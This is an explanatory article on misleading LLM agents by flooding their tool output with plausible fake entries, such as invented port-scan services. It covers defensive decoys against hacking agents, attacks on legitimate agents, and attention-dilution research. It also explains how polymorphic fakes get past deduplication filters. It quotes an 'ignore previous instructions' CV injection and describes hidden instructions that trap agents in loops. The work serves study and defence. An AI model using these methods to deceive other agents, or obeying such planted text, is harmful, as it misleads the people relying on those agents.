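# Context poisoning of LLM agents by large volumes of fabricated tool output

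## What is context poisoning by volume, and how do fake results reach an agent?

Context poisoning by volume is a way of misleading an AI agent by filling the text it works from with many plausible false entries. An agent here is a large language model that repeatedly chooses an action, runs a tool and reads the result. The tool might be a web search, a database query or a network scanner. It returns text, and this output provides most of the agent's information about the outside world.

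Other people often control part of that text. A network's owner decides how its machines answer a scan, and a website's owner decides what a visiting program downloads. Either can add hundreds or thousands of fake entries, which describe things that do not exist or are not what they seem, and leave the agent to find the few real ones. Defenders can do this to slow down an AI system that is attacking them, and attackers can do it to someone else's agent.

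### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in an ordinary program that can act on what the model writes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation from the AI company for people building on its Claude models, breaks the exchange into five steps:

1. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools.
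2. The model replies with a structured request to use one or more of them, for example to scan a certain range of addresses.
3. The program runs the tool and collects the output.
4. The program sends the model a new message containing the earlier conversation, the model's own reply and the tool's output.
5. The cycle repeats from the second step until the model stops asking for tools, usually because it has a final answer.

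An example from Anthropic shows how much an agent's work depends on the fourth step. A user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. On its first turn, the agent runs the tests, and the output lists three failures. It then reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. The edit depends on the output from the first two turns. If the test output had listed three invented failures, the agent could easily have searched for three bugs that did not exist.

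Hacking agents run on the same cycle. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese divide it into planning, execution and analysis of the response, and write one round as A(obj, env, t) → env′. In round t, the agent A chooses an action based on its objective obj and the current environment env, and the action changes the environment to env′. Their defensive system, Mantis, replaces env with Mantis(env), a version of the environment that the defender has altered, and the agent carries on planning as before.

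A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time. This limit is its context window, which developers measure in tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters for Gemini models. In Anthropic's agent software, the window does not reset between turns, so instructions, tool definitions, conversation and tool output all accumulate in it. When the window is nearly full, the software replaces the older history with a summary. A large batch of fake results therefore stays in the window for every later decision until the software summarises it along with the rest of the older history.

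*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes hacking agents that divide the work among three models. A summariser condenses the tool output, a reasoner updates a store of notes and picks the next step, and an executor writes the command. In practice, all three are usually the same model with different prompts and separate context windows. This keeps raw scan results away from the reasoner, but the summariser still has to decide which entries belong in the notes, using only the scan.

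### Why the model cannot look behind the text

As Anthropic explains, the model receives only the developer's description of the tool and the result the program returned, so it does not observe the tool running. A label marks the result as tool output but does not show whether the text is true.

The model handles data by the same mechanism it uses for everything else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with databases, where the engine carries out instructions and treats data separately. A language model only predicts the next token from a run of text. The NCSC's concern is with commands hidden in data, but the same design matters for plain falsehoods, because a line describing a real server and a line describing an imaginary one enter the model in the same form.

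A person who doubts a scan result can phone a colleague or inspect the machine, but an agent has to make another tool call. That result comes back through the same loop and could also be fake. The second call is still useful if it reaches a system that whoever made the fakes doesn't control, or if it requires something the fake can't do. For example, a fake database that responds to a scan but can't complete a login will fail when the agent tries to log in. Each check adds at least one round trip, so an agent with thousands of suspect entries needs either thousands of calls or a way to test them in bulk.

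Ayzenshteyn and colleagues list "reliance on untrusted input" among the weaknesses of hacking agents. A human operator might question inconsistencies, they write, whereas the agent treats everything it collects as valid. Their defence assumes this, but they did not measure it, and they worked with models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are well behind those of late 2026. A current model may be much more suspicious, but unless the agent runs a further test, it can judge the results only by the text in its context window.

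### Three real services among 3,000

Network scanning is a convenient numerical example of this. A computer on a network offers services, such as a website, a database or remote login, and each service listens at a numbered port. TCP, the protocol most of these services use, has 65,535 ports. In a port scan, a program tries to connect to many of these ports and records what happens. If the machine accepts the connection, the port is open. If it refuses, the port is closed, and if a firewall drops the request without replying, the scanner usually reports the port as filtered. The scanner can then send further probes to the open ports to identify the software and its version. The text a service sends to identify itself is called its banner.

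Nmap, the best-known scanner, prints the results as a list with one port to a line. In its simplest form a line holds the port, its state and the usual name of the service there, as in "7/tcp open echo". A fuller service entry also has the machine's address, the software, its version and perhaps a hostname. An invented one might look like this:

`10.20.4.117 5432/tcp open postgresql PostgreSQL DB 14.9 (Ubuntu) host: billing-replica-02`

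An intruder would treat this line as a lead, because the name suggests that the machine holds financial records and the version number narrows down which known flaws are worth trying. The intruder can't tell from the line alone whether the database exists.

Suppose an agent scans a network and gets back 3,003 entries of this kind, of which 3 describe real services and 3,000 are fake. The base rate, the share of real entries before any filtering, is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. An agent that picked entries at random would, on average, try hundreds before it reached a real one.

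The entry above is about 90 characters long, which would be 23 tokens at four characters per token. Addresses, version numbers and punctuation break into shorter tokens than ordinary prose does, so 40 tokens is a reasonable estimate. At that rate, the whole listing comes to about 120,000 tokens.

Current models can fit large volumes of fabricated tool output in their context windows. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for all four of the company's latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The third-party site AI Toolbox lists slightly under 1,050,000 tokens for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

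| Model | Context window (tokens) | Share taken by the 120,000-token listing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 (maximum input 922,000) | 13% of maximum input |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | 200,000 | 60% |
| Llama 3 (older) | 128,000 | 94% |

The last row shows how quickly the problem has changed. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues wrote about agents losing earlier details as the window overflowed, one scan like this could have nearly filled Llama 3's context window. Some agents of the time kept less than their model allowed. PentestGPT, an early penetration-testing assistant, retained only the last five commands in its chat history. A defender would need about 25,000 entries to overflow a million-token window in one go.

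Listings can still overflow the context window, because they accumulate and some products don't offer the full window. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Haiku 5.5 has 500,000 tokens in Cowork, half of what developers get. The 3,003-entry scan now fits, but the agent can still choose badly, because models pick out the right item less reliably when a long input contains many similar ones.

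The volume also costs money. The program resends the accumulated conversation to the model on every turn. At Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million input tokens, the listing adds about 96 cents each time, before any discount for repeated text. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for the whole request once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, and an agent's prompt would pass that threshold on its third scan of this size.

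### Instructions, false facts and floods

The fakes in this example contain no commands, unlike prompt injection, a better-known attack. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input written to be obeyed as an instruction, and it fails if the model does not obey. The NCSC gives the case of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application for interview. Security researchers call this *indirect* injection because the candidate reaches the system through a document rather than directly. Pasquini and colleagues break such attacks into two components, the instructions the adversary wants followed and a trigger phrase that gets the model to treat them as binding.

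A single false fact works when the agent believes it. A defender might leave a note in a configuration file saying that a server was retired last year, or plant a log entry suggesting that an exploit has already failed. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues use false logs and notices like these to make hacking agents give up or skip a machine, and most of their 15 techniques need no prompt injection. But an agent can expose a single falsehood with one good check, for example by connecting to the "retired" server and getting a reply.

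A mass of false entries can still mislead an agent that detects one of them. If a scan contains 3,000 fake entries and the agent tests one and finds no database behind it, 2,999 remain and the real services are hardly easier to find. The agent may attack the wrong target, use up its budget on fakes or conclude that the network holds nothing of use, and any of these outcomes may suit whoever planted the entries. A safeguard that looks for commands in tool output will catch little here, because a fake entry reads like any other line of a scan.

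Defenders can combine injected instructions with large volumes of data. One aim of Mantis is to trap a hacking agent in what Pasquini and colleagues call an "agent-tarpit". A fake file server lets the agent log in without a password, then returns a hidden instruction that leads it into a loop of pointless actions. The defender then tries to maximise the data the agent has to process in each round, to run up the attacker's bill.

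The term "context poisoning" has more than one meaning. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of attack techniques, worked with the security company Zenity to add an entry called *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. The entry covers any manipulation of the context that an agent's model uses, but it centres on persistent manipulation, in which an adversary adds instructions or preferences to the agent's long-term memory or to a conversation thread that the agent will go on reading. MITRE's *Thread* gives the example of a shared Slack channel, where one person's malicious message can affect how the agent later treats everybody else. The software-security foundation OWASP uses the phrase in much the same way. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes its category "Memory & Context Poisoning" as concerned with what happens when an agent carries untrusted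 input forward.

Another entry, MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, comes closer to describing flooded tool output. It covers adversaries who place false information or hidden instructions where an agent's tools will retrieve them. The definition still doesn't specify a quantity, so it would cover both one misleading document and 3,000 invented services.

### Who plants the fakes

In the first of the two settings where this matters, the agent is the intruder. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that the strongest agents can take full administrative control of a cloud account within minutes. Defenders therefore want something in place before the agent arrives. Cox's employer, Tracebit, has an interest in this warning because it sells decoys, which are fakes that a defender plants to mislead or detect an intruder. A honeypot is a decoy in the form of a monitored system or service that the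 intruder can interact with.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues model the contest between defender and agent as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds. The network contains data points X, such as filenames, service banners and log lines. The defender adds to them or edits them, producing X′. Every tool the agent then uses to explore the network returns some subset of X′, so the defender could have planted or altered anything the agent learns there. The defender may aim to stop the agent, delay it until staff can respond, or detect it.

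Two conditions limit this advantage. First, the defender must not break anything or confuse legitimate users, so they can't rename people's files, but they can add many services that no employee has reason to visit. Second, the model assumes that no human steps in while the agent is running. This favours the defender, because a person who saw 3,003 services on a small company's network would probably ask what was going on.

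In the other setting, the agent is doing legitimate work and an attacker writes the fakes. The attacker rarely controls the whole environment, but may control a website, shared document or code that the agent will read. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes websites that recognise an AI agent by its browser's technical fingerprint and serve it a different page from the one humans get. The user who sent the agent would see nothing wrong at the same address. Such an attack can also use volume. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* describes a test of an AI code auditor on scripts containing misleading comments, more than 1,000 in the most extreme cases, to find out whether the density of comments alone would impair its judgement.

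A company can protect its own agent by restricting it to trusted sources or comparing one source with another. A hacking agent cannot do this with its target, because to learn what is on a network, it has to query that network, and the defender writes the responses.

### Portspoof, the forerunner

Defenders were flooding scans with fake results before language-model agents existed. Portspoof, a small Linux program, does this to human attackers and their scanners. An ordinary machine accepts connections only on ports where a service is listening, but a machine running Portspoof answers every connection attempt with SYN+ACK, the TCP signal for an open port. When the scanner then probes for a software version, Portspoof uses a large database of service signatures to send back a valid-looking banner. According to the description in Kali Linux's *portspoof* package, it can do this on all 65,535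 ports.

Real services can stay on their usual ports. The administrator sets a firewall rule that redirects all incoming connections to Portspoof except those to the real services. In the example in Linux Magazine's *Trick Attackers with Portspoof*, the exempt ports are 22 and 80, the standard ports for remote login and websites. A full scan of that machine would show two real services and 65,533 fakes, a far lower base rate than in the 3,003-entry example. At 40 tokens an entry, the listing would take 2.6 million tokens, more than twice what any model in the table can hold.

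Portspoof's author promises scan results that are "to very significant extent meaningless". Linux Magazine's *Flytrap* describes a more modest effect, in which the false signatures slow the scan and force the attacker to evaluate the results by hand. Portspoof is easy to spot because hardly any real machine has every port open. An experienced intruder would recognise the trick, try ports 22 and 80 first because SSH and web servers normally run there, and find the real services. To survive a closer look, fakes have to be fewer and better, spread over many addresses, with names and versions that fit together, as in the listing of 3,003. When the attacker is an agent, its own model, rather than a person, has to sort the results in the same context window it uses to plan the attack.

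## How does a mass of false entries lower a model's chance of picking the real one?

An agent can lose a real entry at several points. Its software may cut the entry from the context window, or a summary may leave it out. If the entry stays, the model may give it too little weight among thousands of others, or mistake a similar fake for it. Even a model that reads the whole list correctly can use up its budget on false leads before it reaches a real one. Some of these problems have shrunk much more than others in newer models.

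### Entries lost before the model chooses

When an agent's history outgrows the context window, its software either compresses the oldest text or cuts it regardless of content. If an agent scans a network and then reads a huge volume of decoy logs, the software can cut the scan results, including the real services, while keeping the decoys that arrived later.

Compression relies on a model to decide what to keep. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that each compaction (its word for such a summary) can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. An agent debugging code can often recover a lost detail by running the test again, but an agent whose scan results are flooded with false entries may not know that anything is missing. The losses also build up. An entry with a 90% chance of surviving each summary has a 59% chance of surviving five.

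Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe three-model hacking agents that summarise from the start, even when the context window has plenty of room. If the summariser leaves an entry out of the notes, the reasoner can't choose it unless the agent scans again.

Suppose the summary has room for 30 of the 3,003 entries in the running example, and the summariser is equally likely to pick any entry, real or fake. The chance that at least one of the three real services appears in the summary is about 3%. If the summariser is ten times as likely to pick each real entry as each fake one, the chance is still only about 25%.

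According to Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, PentestGPT stores all potential leads in its notes without checking whether they are legitimate, so the agent keeps referring to machines and files that don't exist. In one test, they lured it into listing every writable file on a system, more than 2,000 in all. The listing stayed in the agent's history and slowed all its later steps 60-fold.

Better note-taking may not solve this, because a language model also writes the notes. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested three "context engineering" methods in *Lost in the Noise*: refining the prompt, using external memory and organising the context into a playbook. None made models noticeably more robust to distractors. The methods often removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task needed.

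### Diluted attention

A model can also miss the real entry even when the whole list is in its context window. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine which parts of a text matter. As the model produces each new token, components called attention heads score the earlier tokens against the current position. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives weights that add up to 1. Each head then passes on a weighted average of what the tokens contain. The more weight the fake entries take, the less the real entry contributes to that average.

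A simplified case with one head shows the effect of numbers. Treat each entry as a single item, give all N fakes a score of 0 and give the one real entry a score of d. The real entry's weight is then

w = e^d / (e^d + N)

| Score advantage of the real entry (d) | 30 fakes | 300 fakes | 3,000 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.33% | 0.033% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% | 4.7% |
| 8 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

With an advantage of 5, the real entry gets most of the weight against 30 fakes but very little against 3,000. To keep half the weight against N fakes, it needs an advantage of ln N, which is about 8 for 3,000 fakes.

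*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives a minimum attention weight of 1 / (1 + (L − 1)e^−μ) for a target token in a text of L tokens, where μ is the smallest margin by which the target outscores any other token. This is the formula above with N = L − 1 and d = μ. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) similarly proves that the margin required under softmax grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

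The advantage the real entry needs grows with the logarithm of the number of fakes, so ten times as many fakes require only 2.3 more points. But the weights a model learned in training limit how far apart its scores can be. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) considers a head whose scores all lie between −σ and σ. No token can then outscore another by more than 2σ, so once the text is longer than roughly e^(2σ) tokens, even the most relevant token must lose some of its attention weight to the others.

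Real fakes wouldn't all get the same score, and a few might score high by chance. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, model this by drawing each distractor's score at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The highest of N such scores tends to rise with N, at roughly σ√(2 ln N), or 2.6σ for 30 distractors and 4σ for 3,000. They prove that accuracy A can't exceed a limit:

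A ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) · Φ(b/σ)^N

Here a₀ is the accuracy of a model that no longer uses the evidence, b is the score at which a single distractor takes too much weight from the evidence, and Φ(b/σ) is the probability that one distractor scores below b. If b is 3σ, each distractor has a 0.135% chance of reaching b. The chance that none of them reaches b is 96% with 30 distractors and 1.7% with 3,000.

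There is little evidence for this exact curve. Ghaffari and colleagues examined two small open models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B, and found that the attention scores didn't follow the assumed distribution, although the average maximum in Llama was within 7% of the prediction. They also asked GPT-4o to find one fact in a passage from a novel that contained several decoy facts. It answered correctly in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight out of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Every wrong answer was one of the decoys, which fits the theory, but accuracy didn't keep falling beyond 300 sentences, and ten trials per length are too few to show the shape of a curve.

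Researchers have measured the dilution itself more convincingly. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that in one model, the entropy of attention, a measure of how widely it spreads, rose from 4.44 nats at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. That is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 85 tokens in the short text and nearly 1,200 in the long one. Sharpening the attention scores as the text grew recovered much of the lost accuracy.

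In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced how the effect on attention leads to wrong answers. They trained a small model, BlockSearch, to read a collection of documents and identify the one that answers a query. In the layer where the model selects its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000, about a million tokens. The layer's total output shrank by only 36% because material from wrong documents replaced material from the right one. Accuracy on a standard set of search queries fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

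Two fixes support dilution as the cause in BlockSearch. One multiplied the scores by a factor proportional to ln N, so that the right document's advantage grew at the rate given by the formula. The other let only the 256 highest-scoring documents into the later layers. Each raised accuracy at 10,000 documents to between 16% and 19%. However, BlockSearch was trained on collections of only 256 documents, so the largest test collection was about 40 times the size of those used in training.

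The accuracy of Google's Gemini-3-flash, which had no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same documents. Dilution may explain little of that drop, because Gollapudi and colleagues found one almost as large, from 95.5% to 20.2%, in a dense retriever. This ordinary search model converts each document separately into a list of numbers and compares it with the query, so documents can't take attention from one another.

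The larger collections were harder not only because they were longer but also because they held more wrong documents that resembled the right one. The researchers had chosen 24 close but wrong documents for each query. A collection of 500 documents held, on average, one of these for every four queries, while the full collection held all 24 for each query.

### What the one-head formula leaves out

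A real model has many heads in many layers, and some heads can find an entry that others miss. In BlockSearch with 5,000 documents, at least one head in the layer ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, but the heads' combined scores did so for only 6%. A model that reasons in writing can also copy a promising entry into its notes, which sets it apart from the rest of the list.

Low attention weight on the real entry does not always change the model's answer. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* notes that models rescale each layer's output, so a faint signal can recover if the surrounding text adds nothing that competes with it. In the paper's memory task, a model must recall the last value written to a store, and dilution can cause errors as the number of competing writes grows. A few hundred invented services might therefore interfere more with an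 agent's reading of a port scan than a thousand pages of a novel would.

Ghaffari and colleagues similarly distinguish the total number of distractors from the "effective" number, which counts only those that score close enough to the real item to compete with it. If an agent is looking for a PostgreSQL database and only 200 of the 3,000 fake entries are described as one, N is closer to 200 for that decision.

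The advantage d also depends on the fakes. If nothing in the text distinguishes a fake from a real entry, d is 0 and the weight is 1/(N + 1), the same as a random guess. A defender can push d below zero by making the fakes more attractive than the real services, such as by giving them software versions with well-known vulnerabilities.

### Fakes that resemble the target

Early research on long contexts focused mostly on length and position. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) found that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a prompt and worst when it was in the middle. *Context Rot* (2025), by the AI retrieval company Chroma, reports a later test of 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Moving the target sentence between 11 positions made no notable difference, but adding sentences similar to it did.

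In one of these tests, the model had to find the best writing tip the narrator had received from a college classmate, which was to write every week. The distractors changed a detail, for example by attributing the tip to a professor or calling it the classmate's worst. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and their effect grew as the surrounding text got longer. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer, whereas the GPT models often gave a wrong answer with confidence. A hacking agent that found no answer might end its attack, while one that settled on a wrong answer might pursue a decoy.

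To separate the effect of resemblance from that of length, *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) varied the density of distractors while keeping length and task fixed. The model tested, a version of Qwen2.5 7B built for million-token inputs, performed worse as the density rose.

Ghaffari and colleagues gave models 300 records in about 20,000 tokens and asked for a fact that only one record contained. The other 299 were unrelated notes, facts of a different kind from the same fictional world, records with identical wording about other characters, or identically worded records about characters with the same surname. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly with the first two kinds. Their accuracy dropped most with identically worded records about other characters. Of the four kinds, these are the most similar to port scan output, where every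 line has the same format. A shared surname did less harm, perhaps because the models could still tell the characters apart by first name.

Only Claude's drop, from 100% to 88.9%, was statistically significant. It amounts to four wrong answers out of 36, and about a third of the calls to Claude had failed for technical reasons.

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) used whole documents of 10 to 40 pages as distractors. For each of 270 questions, a model received the source document alone or with two or four distractors. The distractors were either on the same topic or taken from those for other questions, so the two sets were about equally long. Lee and colleagues instead used a language model to write a distractor for each question in 11 existing datasets, and compared it with a randomly chosen document.

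| Experiment and model | No added text | Unrelated text | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of 11 datasets: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8% | 70.8% | 48.0% |
| The same: gpt-oss-120b | 72.0% | 61.1% | 50.2% |
| Lee and colleagues, retail tool-use tasks: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.8% | 70.4% | 25.2% |
| Ghaffari and colleagues, same-format records: Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 100% | 88.9% |
| The same: GPT-4.1 | – | 100% | 96.7% |
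| Luo and colleagues, four documents: gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| The same: gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| The same: grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

Look-alikes did more harm than unrelated text in every row except the one for gemini-3.5-flash, but the size of the effect varied greatly. Luo and colleagues tested newer models, which may account for part of the difference. Their distractors also differed, because they removed any document that might contain the answer, leaving mostly harmless text on the same subject. A distractor tailored to the question can suggest a wrong path to an answer, much as a fake service gives an intruder something to attack.

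In Lee and colleagues' experiments, models wrote longer chains of reasoning and got fewer answers right when the distractors resembled the question more closely. Longer distractors didn't have the same effect on how much the models wrote, so length did not seem to be the problem. The researchers conclude that the models mistook similar text for useful information and spent their effort working through it.

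Another experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues shows a limit that no model can overcome by reading more carefully. They hid a sentence with a secret code among 50 others and gave the text to Gemma 3 4B, with 15 trials per condition. The model always found the code when the other sentences were all generic filler. Accuracy fell to 67% with one decoy sentence that gave a different code, 33% with two decoys, 7% with five and zero with 50.

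The decoys had the same wording as the true sentence except for the code, so nothing in the prompt marked the right answer. Even a perfect reader could do no better than guess among the codes, which would score 50%, 33%, 17% and 2%, close to Gemma's results. The researchers, however, take those results as evidence that a few confusable decoys cause most of the loss in accuracy.

Most long-context tests contain a clue that identifies the right answer, and a better model can learn to find it. But if a port scan lists 3,000 fakes with names, versions and addresses as plausible as those of the three real services, the scan contains no such clue, and the agent has to test the services to find out which are real.

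### How agents follow leads

What an agent does with the list can matter as much as how well it reads it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues list seven weaknesses of hacking agents:

- **Training bias:** agents favour patterns that were common in training, such as famous vulnerabilities and the username "admin".
- **Reliance on untrusted input:** they accept the logs, filenames and settings they collect as valid.
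- **Memory and context limits:** earlier details drop out of the window, while irrelevant text that stays in it goes on affecting decisions.
- **Search behaviour:** they tend to exhaust one lead before they try another.
- **Hallucination:** they invent things that are not in the environment, such as credentials they expect to find.
- **Sensitivity to special characters:** invisible or rare characters can garble what the model reads.
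- **Alignment constraints:** planted text can set off the model's safety training and make it refuse to continue.

The researchers link flooding mainly to untrusted input and limited memory, but an agent's search behaviour multiplies its effect. To test this, they gave PentestGPT access to a file server with many ordinary folders and one called "private_docs", which contained a chain of 250 nested folders with similarly enticing names. In 20 trials, the agent consistently followed the chain to the bottom, a pattern known as depth-first search.

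In the running example, an agent that tests the 3,003 entries in random order will reach its first real service at about the 751st, on average. That takes 751 tool calls if the agent makes one quick check per entry, but about 7,500 if it makes ten calls on each fake before giving up. Depth-first search works well when most leads are genuine, but here the agent would thoroughly investigate hundreds of fakes before reaching a real service.

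False leads can also produce more false leads. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe log entries in which an administrator logs in from one address after another, each of which gives the agent a new place to look. They also planted three files that sent the agent from one to the next in search of a password, then back to the first. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes recognised the loop but followed it again to "double check". PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, began to imagine hidden files after three rounds and hidden credentials after eight, adding false leads of its own to its context.

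Lee and colleagues found a related effect outside hacking. They gave reasoning models an agent workflow with tools such as document search and a calculator. The tools improved results on clean tasks, but once the researchers added distractors, the agents did worse than the same models without tools. They suggest that the agents trusted tool output too readily, carried mistaken ideas from one planning step into the next, and ran searches based on those ideas that brought in more irrelevant text. They didn't test these explanations separately, so we don't know how much each contributed.

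Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expect all seven weaknesses to persist because they attribute them to how language models are designed and trained. They trace the search behaviour to models generating text one token at a time and not reasoning along several paths in parallel. But it is doubtful that this behaviour will persist. They observed it in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, and a developer can tell an agent to check each lead briefly before pursuing any of them, or write a program that enforces this.

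### How far newer models have reduced the effect

Overflow is much less of a problem now that context windows are larger, and developers have also changed how agents handle a full window. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one window to the next instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. According to OpenAI, earlier windows remain searchable, so the model can recover a test result missing from its notes. The agent still has to choose the right search terms, and searching for "database" in a scan flooded with fake entries would return the fakes too.

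Models that accept very long inputs don't always find the right item in them. In MRCR, a test that Chroma describes, a model must find a particular instance of a request, such as the third, in a long conversation that contains several similar ones. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a blog post from March 2026, compares scores on a version with eight targets. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% at a million tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens.

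More recent models seem to handle irrelevant material better. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested eight, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on long texts that described scientific papers and what they cited. It filled the remaining space with code, essays, books, Wikipedia articles or papers unrelated to the question. Neither the choice of filler nor longer reasoning reliably changed accuracy. None of these experiments covered Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, which may do better still.

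The models in *GraphNIAH* had more trouble with longer searches. For some questions, they had to say whether one paper was connected to another through a chain of citations, all stated in the text. When the chain was 16 or 32 papers long, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than chance, mostly because they answered no. Tran and Saparov conclude that current models often stop searching before they reach the answer.

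PentestGPT did the opposite when it went through 250 folders. The *GraphNIAH* models were searching a fixed text, and an agent with tools may be more persistent. But if a hacking agent also gives up early, it could test a few dozen fakes, find nothing behind them and report that the network has no services worth attacking.

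## Why does deduplication fail when every fake is different?

If 3,000 fakes hide three real services, an obvious remedy is deduplication, which removes or merges identical or nearly identical entries before the model reads the list. The program that runs the agent's tools can do this in ordinary code, without using any of the model's context window. Deduplication works as long as the fakes resemble one another more than the real entries do, so anyone who wants to defeat it has to make the fakes differ. Fakes that come from one source but differ in wording and detail are called *polymorphic*.

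### A word from computer viruses

Early antivirus programs recognised a virus by its signature, a sequence of bytes found in every copy. Virus writers responded by encrypting the body of the virus, but each copy still needed a readable routine to decrypt itself, and antivirus programs could search for that routine instead. In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote a virus known as 1260, which randomised its decryption routine as well. Such code is polymorphic, or "many-shaped", because its form changes from copy to copy while its function stays the same.

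Other viruses assembled their decryption routines from a small stock of prepared pieces, which gave perhaps a few hundred versions. Antivirus companies could still catch these by writing a signature for each piece. For fully polymorphic viruses, they needed a different approach, such as running the suspect file in a simulated computer until it decrypted itself and then examining the result.

Deduplicating tool output runs into much the same problem. There are several methods, and each can tolerate more variation than the one before.

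### Exact hashing

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length value. Identical texts always produce the same value, while changing one character produces a completely different one. A program can therefore hash every entry and keep only the first with each value. This is fast, and with a function such as SHA-256 there is practically no risk of merging two different entries.

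Deduplication by exact matching removes only identical documents, so any difference between the fakes defeats it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024) tested this method on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using documents fetched from a collection. The attack added false documents to the collection, each containing a passage that GPT-4 had written separately to support a wrong answer. It succeeded for 90% to 99% of questions, depending on the dataset and the version of the attack. Removing documents with matching SHA-256 hashes left all of these rates unchanged. Newer models would not change that result, because the filter runs before any model reads the documents.

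*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) reports that a deduplication filter made one version of an attack on a collection of images paired with text much weaker but did not weaken another. In the first version, all the fakes used an exact copy of the image in the user's query, and the filter removed all but one of them. In the second, the attackers made the pictures with an image generator and then altered them slightly, and the filter found no duplicates.

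Exact hashing is even less useful on a port scan, because every line contains an address and a port, and no two services share both. It would remove none of the 3,003 lines in the running example, even if the defender had given every fake the same name and version.

### Hashing after normalising

The usual fix is to strip out the fields that are expected to vary, such as addresses and dates, and hash what remains. *Predicting IPv4 Services Across All Ports* (2023), which presents a system for predicting which ports are open on which internet addresses, describes using this method on real scans at large scale. In March 2021, the researchers scanned all 65,535 ports on a random 1% of addresses. On 96% of the ports, the vast majority of the services they found belonged to hosts running "pseudo services" on more than 1,000 consecutive ports. A typical pseudo service is a web page that loads successfully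 but only displays a message that no service is there.

To clean the data, the researchers removed fields that normally change from one reply to the next, including the date, cookies and the random bytes in an encrypted connection. They then discarded all services on the same host whose remaining data matched, which eliminated more than 80% of the pseudo services.

The rest varied in places the researchers had not expected. For example, an error page might include an incident number or a timestamp, which changed both the text and its length. If an incident number is enough to get past a normaliser, a defender who is trying to get past one should have little difficulty.

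Portspoof, the program that makes every port on a machine look open, is designed to vary its fake services. It has more than 9,000 service signatures, written as patterns with gaps that it fills with random characters. In a sample scan on Portspoof's own page, port 23 is a "MacOS X Server ftpd" with the version number 790751705, and port 5000 is a "D-Link DSL-eTjM". A normaliser that masks digits would remove the random version number, but it would also need a rule for recognising that "eTjM" is in the place of a model number.

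A language model can vary everything else too by inventing a plausible product, version, hostname and banner for each entry. A normaliser could strip those fields as well, but then it would have almost nothing left to compare, and the real services would look the same as the fakes.

### Shingles and MinHash

Near-duplicate detection measures how much two texts overlap. The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* sets out the standard method, which search engines can use to avoid showing two almost identical pages. It starts by cutting each text into *shingles*, which are all the strings of *k* characters that occur in it. With k = 2, the text "abcdabd" gives the set {ab, bc, cd, da, bd}. The Jaccard similarity of two sets S and T is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either:

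J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0.

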